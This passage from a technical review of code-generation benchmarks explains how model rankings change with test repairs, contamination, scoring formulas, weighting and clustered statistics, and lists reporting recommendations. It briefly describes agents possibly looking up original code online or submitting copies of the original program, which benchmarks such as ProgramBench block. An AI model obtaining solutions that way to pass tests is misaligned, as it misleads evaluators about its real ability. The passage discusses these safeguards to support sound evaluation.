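The repairs also changed the ranking of the models. With holistic synthesis, Gemini 3 Flash went from last place to first, as its share of completely correct methods rose from 31% to 81%. No other model gained more than five points, which suggests that some recurring feature of Gemini's code conflicted with the old benchmark.

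Removing errors accounts for only part of the gains. Liang and colleagues also added examples and missing details about inputs and outputs, which made the tasks clearer and perhaps easier. The repaired tests cover every line of the reference solutions but, as Liang and colleagues caution, may still miss some behaviour.

### Solutions remembered from training or found online

Most project-level benchmarks are based on public software, so a model may have seen the original code in training, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce original fixes or details of the task descriptions for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. An agent with internet access can also look up the original code while it works. In both cases, the code may pass every test without showing that the model could have written it independently.

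Ding and colleagues looked for memorized code in one run of E2E-SWE per model. For each generated file, they measured the share of sequences of 12 consecutive tokens that also occurred in the original project. This overlap exceeded 50% on 30 of the 186 tasks for Claude Fable 5, 25 for Claude Opus 5 and 24 for Claude Opus 4.8. For eight of the other ten models, it never exceeded 50%.

High overlap didn't guarantee success. The success rates of these three models on high-overlap tasks were 0.6 points lower, 9.6 points higher and 5.3 points higher, respectively, than on the remaining tasks. With so few high-overlap tasks, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, and the tasks may also differ in difficulty.

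If Claude Opus 5 had failed all 25 of its high-overlap tasks, its score would have been about ten points lower, below that of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose overlap never exceeded 15%. Failing all of them is implausible, since Claude Opus 5 solves about two thirds of its other tasks. But the overlap measure can miss remembered code that a model has reorganised or translated into another programming language.

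Lookup is easier to prevent than to detect. Yang and colleagues used AI judges to detect it, but the judges disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether an agent could read the source code of outside libraries already on its machine. ProgramBench therefore blocks internet access, and its grader deletes any copies of the original program so that an agent can't submit one.

| Benchmark | Defence against remembered code | Defence against lookup | Main limit |
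|---|---|---|---|
| JavaBench | Students had to keep assignments and solutions confidential | Models write code without tools | A leak could go unnoticed |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Hidden tests | None in the original runs, where agents could use a browser | The original projects are public |
| RAL-Bench | Excludes projects from other public benchmarks | Models write each project in one pass, without tools | Models may still have seen the projects in training |
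| E2E-SWE | Measures overlap with the original code | No internet access | Reorganised code can escape detection |
| ProgramBench | Separate experiment that requires a different programming language | No internet access, and the program's file is unreadable | A model can translate code that it remembers |

Working offline also prevents agents from reading documentation and installing packages, which programmers routinely do. E2E-SWE partly makes up for this by installing the required packages in advance.

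OpenAI recommends investing in new tasks that experts write privately. Private authorship reduces the risk of contamination, but if the tests also stay private, outsiders can't check them for the kinds of defects auditors found in SWE-bench Verified and ClassEval.

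## Reading results when the measures disagree

In JavaBench's published scores, the best model changes with the measure, the grading unit and the synthesis strategy. RealBench has an even sharper reversal. Before choosing a model from such results, a reader has to find out whether the measures disagree for a good reason, because of the calculation method, or by chance.

### Two reversals in JavaBench

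Cao and colleagues give each model's scores on the four games, but no overall score. The averages below are new calculations from those scores, in per cent, with each game weighted equally. The first four columns are for holistic synthesis, and the last two average the holistic, independent and incremental results.

| Model | Class-wise compilation | Class-wise pass | Test-wise compilation | Test-wise pass | Class-wise pass, all strategies | Test-wise pass, all strategies |
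|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80.4 | 79.5 | 40.7 | 34.6 | 72.5 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 78.1 | 76.8 | 44.8 | 33.1 | 70.0 | 25.9 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 72.9 | 71.9 | 40.6 | 32.2 | 63.4 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 72.4 | 69.6 | 35.0 | 23.9 | 69.5 | 24.1 |
| WizardCoder 15B | 57.8 | 56.8 | 13.7 | 13.2 | 45.4 | 4.4 |

With holistic synthesis, DeepSeek-Coder 33B leads GPT-3.5 by 4.1 points on test-wise compilation but trails it by 1.4 points on test-wise passing. Its lead comes mostly from Sokoban, where 25 of its 35 checks compiled, compared with six for GPT-3.5. But those 25 earned only as much credit as 12 full passes. GPT-3.5 did best on Inertia, where 60 of its 85 checks compiled and all 60 passed in full. DeepSeek-Coder 33B therefore lost 11.6 points between compiling and passing, while GPT-3.5 lost only 6.1.

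The grading unit causes the other reversal. By average score over the three strategies, GPT-3.5 ranks first when graded by class but third when graded by test unit, behind both DeepSeek models.

Cao and colleagues rank DeepSeek-Coder 33B first, GPT-3.5 second and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B third, without saying how they combined the measures. No single column of the table gives this order, but adding each model's places in the last two columns does, with totals of three, four and five. The ranking is a fair overall impression, but a reader who cares about one measure is better off using that column.

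### A RealBench model that runs best and passes least

The table shows RealBench's results for the 17 projects of 500 to 1,000 lines, when the models wrote them file by file with the full design diagrams. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Completion | Execution | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.8 | 63.6 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 44.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.0 | 27.9 | 4.1 |
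| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 84.7 | 36.5 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.0 | 46.2 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.4 | 39.7 | 8.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest completion and execution rates but the lowest test pass rate. The two models that wrote the smallest share of the required code passed the most tests. If Gemini is left out, the remaining five models rank almost the same by execution as by tests, so execution is a better guide than completion.

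Gemini's results with another strategy show the same conflict. When it wrote each of these projects in one pass, 16.5% of its components ran and it passed 6.0% of the tests. Switching to file-by-file writing nearly quadrupled the execution rate but slightly lowered the test pass rate, so choosing the strategy by execution rate would have favored the one that did worse on the tests.

### Finding the cause

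When a model does well on completion and compilation but badly on tests, stubs are an obvious possible cause. In RealBench, a method that just returns an empty list counts as complete and runs without trouble. Gemini's scores fit this pattern, but they would also fit code that does real work and expects the wrong arguments, a mistake Li and colleagues found in the generated projects. Reading a few dozen of the methods that ran but failed their tests would show which is more common.

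A single faulty class can also make a model's test-wise score much lower than its class-wise score, as probably happened on Jeson Mor and with GPT-3.5 on Inertia. With holistic synthesis, 59 of GPT-3.5's 70 class-wise checks and 60 of its 85 test-wise checks on Inertia compiled. With incremental synthesis, 50 of the class-wise checks compiled, but none of the test-wise checks did. The nine additional class-wise failures could include all five attempts at one widely used class, which could have kept every test unit from compiling.

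This one result strongly affects the ranking. If GPT-3.5 had kept its holistic test-wise score on Inertia, its average over the three strategies would be 25.3% instead of 19.5%, ahead of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and within a point of DeepSeek-Coder 33B. To test whether the suspect class caused the failures, a grader can replace only that class with the reference version, rerun the failed units, and check whether most now pass.

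Two percentages can also disagree because they have different denominators. In these 17 RealBench projects, the execution rate is calculated over an average of about 44 components per project, and the test pass rate over about 33 tests. A model could get dozens of small helper functions to run and still fail most tests because a few central functions are wrong. A fairer comparison would count, for each test, whether all the components it needs exist and run, and then whether the test passes. JavaBench's compilation and pass rates already cover the same checks, so different denominators can't explain why GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Coder 33B swap places between them.

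Leaving out failed runs also changes the denominator. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 changes to existing software projects, with five scored runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. These scores exclude runs that reached the limit on steps or output, which removed 27 of Claude Opus 5.5's runs and none of GPT-6 Astra's. If those 27 runs had counted as zero and were spread evenly over the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored about 63.9%, almost level with GPT-6 Astra. Excluding such runs makes sense for measuring what a model can do with enough time, but a user with the same limits would get unfinished work.

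How projects are weighted can also change how the models rank. If JavaBench weighted its roughly 43 test units equally, rather than its projects, the test-wise pass rates would be 40.4% for GPT-3.5, 36.8% for Phind-CodeLlama, 32.3% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 30.6% for DeepSeek-Coder 33B. DeepSeek-Coder 33B would fall from second place to fourth. GPT-3.5 would also lead on compilation, with 96 compiled checks to DeepSeek-Coder 33B's 84, so compilation and tests would no longer rank these two models in opposite orders.

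The cleanest way to test whether scoring affects a ranking is to apply different formulas to the same outputs. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, did this for eight agents that appear on two benchmarks for making existing code run faster. GSO counts a task as solved if the new code is correct and at least as fast as an expert's version. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the expert's and takes the harmonic mean of these ratios, which gives very low ratios heavy weight. The two official rankings disagreed on nine of the 28 pairs of agents. When SWE-fficiency's outputs were scored by a GSO-style rule, the rankings disagreed on six. The formula accounts for part of the disagreement, and the rest comes from differences in the tasks and in what the agents did on them.

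The harmonic mean adds up the inverses of the ratios, so a task where the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the sum, while a failed task can add up to 1,000. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task out of 498 made up 33.6% of the sum. When Chen, Sun and colleagues capped each task's contribution at 2, six of the eight agents changed rank. A heavy penalty may be right for someone who can't risk a severe slowdown, but the ranking then mostly reflects each agent's few worst results.

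### How much four projects can settle

A difference may be too small to need a deeper explanation. A simple first check is to leave out one project at a time and recompute the pass rates. The table shows the resulting test-wise pass rates, in per cent, with holistic synthesis.

| Projects counted | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Phind-CodeLlama 34B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | WizardCoder 15B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
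| All four | 34.6 | 33.1 | 32.2 | 23.9 | 13.2 |
| Without Pipe Mania | 25.3 | 24.2 | 23.6 | 27.0 | 12.1 |
| Without Jeson Mor | 46.1 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.8 | 17.6 |
| Without Inertia | 22.6 | 34.4 | 22.2 | 8.3 | 7.2 |
| Without Sokoban | 44.3 | 32.7 | 40.1 | 28.3 | 16.0 |

Three different models take first place depending on which game is missing. Only WizardCoder's last place survives every time.

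A confidence interval gives a similar answer. GPT-3.5's lead over DeepSeek-Coder 33B was 2.3 points on Pipe Mania, −8.7 on Jeson Mor, 41.2 on Inertia and −28.9 on Sokoban. The average is 1.4 points and the standard deviation is 29.5. For four projects, the usual 95% interval is

`1.4 ± 3.18 × 29.5 / √4`

or about −45 to +48 points. These results are compatible with either model being far better on other projects of this kind. The interval treats the four games as a random sample of such projects, which they aren't, and it assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve. It should be read as a sign of how little the data can show. Someone interested only in these four games would face less uncertainty, because only the variation between runs would matter.

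Even if one model won all four projects, that would be weak evidence that it is better. If two models were equally good and ties were impossible, one or the other would win all four one time in eight. The chance of one model winning every project falls below 5% only when there are at least six.

JavaBench may not have much more evidence than this, even with 396 tests in some 43 units, because the units within a project tend to pass or fail together. On Inertia with holistic synthesis, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B each compiled exactly 60 of 85 checks, as they would if the same 12 units compiled in every attempt and the same five always failed.

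Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if items from the same group are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always give the same result. With m items in each group, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent items by a factor called the design effect:

`design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ`

GPT-3.5's test-wise scores on the four games were 62%, 0%, 71% and 5%. A spread that wide implies a within-project correlation (ρ) of roughly 0.5 or more, though four projects allow only a crude estimate. With ρ at 0.5 and nearly 11 units per project, the design effect is about 6, so the 43 units give about as much information as seven independent ones.

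The correlation can be much weaker, as in SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 repair tasks come from 12 code repositories. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) analysed 129 submissions to this benchmark and found a median ρ of 0.034. This is plausible because each task needs a separate repair, whereas all the test units of a JavaBench project run parts of the same generated program. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark.

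Adding tests to the same projects therefore helps less than adding projects. Qiu found an extreme case in a set of school mathematics problems, where many problems share a template and ρ was 0.74. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points with 100 problems from ten. Raising the number of variants per template from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

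### Calculating an interval for grouped tests

The usual standard error formulas assume that items are independent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a clustered version. For every pair of items in the same group, it multiplies one item's difference from the overall average by the other's and adds the products to the variance. If items in a group tend to be above or below average together, most products are positive and the confidence interval becomes wider. The same method can compare two models by using the difference between their scores on each item.

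This correction needs a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tested a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole repositories at random, with repeats, and recalculates the score many times. An interval meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and never with one. Bootstrapping JavaBench's four games would therefore probably give too narrow an interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also found that standard intervals fail on small sets of grouped questions, and that a Bayesian model that accounts for the groups did better in simulations.

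With a small benchmark, evaluators can instead estimate ρ from earlier results. Qiu estimated it from ten earlier SWE-bench submissions and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. The wider intervals contained the true score 94% to 95% of the time, even when all the tasks came from one repository. Three earlier submissions were nearly enough to achieve this coverage. However, ρ varied between submissions, so a value from older models may not suit a new one.

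Comparing many models on many measures can make differences appear significant by chance. Five models form ten pairs, so five measures give 50 comparisons. If all the models were equally good, about two or three of these would still appear significant at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, tests every pair and applies a correction such as Holm's, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. The correction should cover the measures as well as the models if the author might highlight whichever measure shows a difference.

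### Close rankings on larger benchmarks

Even hundreds of tasks may not give a clear ranking when the leading models have similar scores. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied a snapshot of 173 SWE-bench Verified entries, two of which tied for first at 79.2% (success rates elsewhere had reached 97% by September 2026). They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, with replacement, and ranked all the entries again each time. The two leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the ranges of plausible ranks for 13 entries overlapped enough to place them in one leading group.

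Xu and colleagues also estimate that the leaders' scores were 0.9 points too high. The highest score among many usually reflects some luck as well as skill, so it would tend to fall on a new set of tasks. The same bias arises when a developer calculates several measures and advertises the one on which its model did best.

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, recalculated SWE-bench Verified scores with every repository counted equally. Scores moved by up to 12 points, and an entry that had solved 78.8% of the tasks overtook the two leaders, but its lead was small compared with the uncertainty. Huang classed 39 of the 45 pairs among the top ten entries as undecided, either because the 95% interval for the difference included zero or because the gap was smaller than two points. Most changes of order at the top were therefore among entries that the benchmark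 couldn't separate. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) tested 29 pairs of leading entries and found that the data couldn't separate any pair.

Comparing two models task by task is more precise than checking whether their separate intervals overlap, because it removes the effect of some tasks being harder for all models. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Fable 5.1's interval ran from 42.8% to 50.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 35.7% to 44.3%. These intervals overlap, but the task-by-task comparison puts Claude Fable 5.1 ahead by 1.6 to 10.5 points. The comparison between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra remained undecided because the interval for Claude Opus 5.5's lead, −1.4 to 9.7 points, includes zero.

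Vrdoljak and colleagues calculated intervals for a different choice of tasks that were two to ten times as wide as those for repeated runs on the same tasks. A leaderboard that reports only the variation between runs can therefore make a ranking look much more certain than it is.

Sometimes the measures disagree because the models have different strengths. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once in five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 is the more promising choice for someone who can check several attempts, and GPT-6 Astra for someone who needs every attempt to succeed.

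The ranking of Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash depends on how the same runs are summarized. Their average scores, 33.5% and 32.5%, were too close to separate them. Qwen scored higher on 64 tasks and DeepSeek on 32, a split that would rarely happen by chance between equal models. However, DeepSeek earned full credit in 3.0% of its runs, compared with 1.0% for Qwen. Qwen was usually slightly better, but DeepSeek occasionally did much better. The difference in full credit is only about ten runs out of 500, so it is weaker evidence than the split by task.

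### Matching the measure to the question

The right main measure depends on what someone wants to find out.

| Purpose | Main measure | Useful beside it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating faults | Class-wise pass rate, or scores by feature if there is no skeleton | Completion, compilation and test-wise pass rates | Reference code can hide classes that don't fit together |
| Comparing weak models | Test-wise pass rate, or test pass rate on whole projects | Compilation rate and a stub baseline | One shared fault or one project can decide the order |
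| Judging usable software | Full resolution of whole projects | Test pass rate and the share of tasks solved in every run | One defective test can fail a correct program |

Partial scores may rank weak models without showing that any of them is useful. The nine models that Yang and colleagues tested on ProgramBench could be ranked by partial score, but all nine scored zero on full resolution. For a reader choosing a tool for unsupervised work, those zeros matter more than the ranking.

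When two measures favour different models, the following steps help to decide what to conclude:

1. Choose the main measure from the purpose, ideally before seeing any results.
2. Calculate the difference between the models on each project, the average difference and an interval that treats projects as the units. Leave out one project at a time as a check.
3. If the interval includes zero, treat the models as tied on that measure and choose by cost, speed or reliability. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, for example, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 33 steps per run and Claude Opus 5.5 took 160.
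4. If the difference is clear, make sure both measures cover the same tasks and treat unfinished runs the same way. Then rescore the same outputs with the other weighting.
5. Look for stubs and for a class that the failed tests have in common, and rerun the tests with the reference version of that class.
6. If the disagreement remains, report both results and say which kind of user each model suits.

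Other people can repeat these steps only if the authors publish enough detail. Cao and colleagues' scores for each project make it possible to recalculate JavaBench's rankings, but the number of test units has to be inferred from the percentages. For a score to be comparable with others, a report should state:

- the exact versions of the model and the benchmark, the scaffold, the tools, the internet access, and the limits on time, turns and tokens
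- what the model received, and whether it wrote the project in one pass, by file, by class or by method
- the temperature and top-p or the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, the value of k, and how answers for different parts were combined
- whether the grader ran single classes, test units or whole projects, how many of each there were, and which parts came from the reference solution
- what each percentage counts, and whether unfinished code, failed builds, timeouts and excluded runs count as zero
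- whether projects, tasks or tests have equal weight, and whether a project can earn partial credit
- how many tests each project has, how much of the original code they cover, and any known defects
- the number of separate projects and an interval based on them, with the variation between runs reported separately
- the result of every attempt on every test, or at least on every project, so that others can apply a different measure
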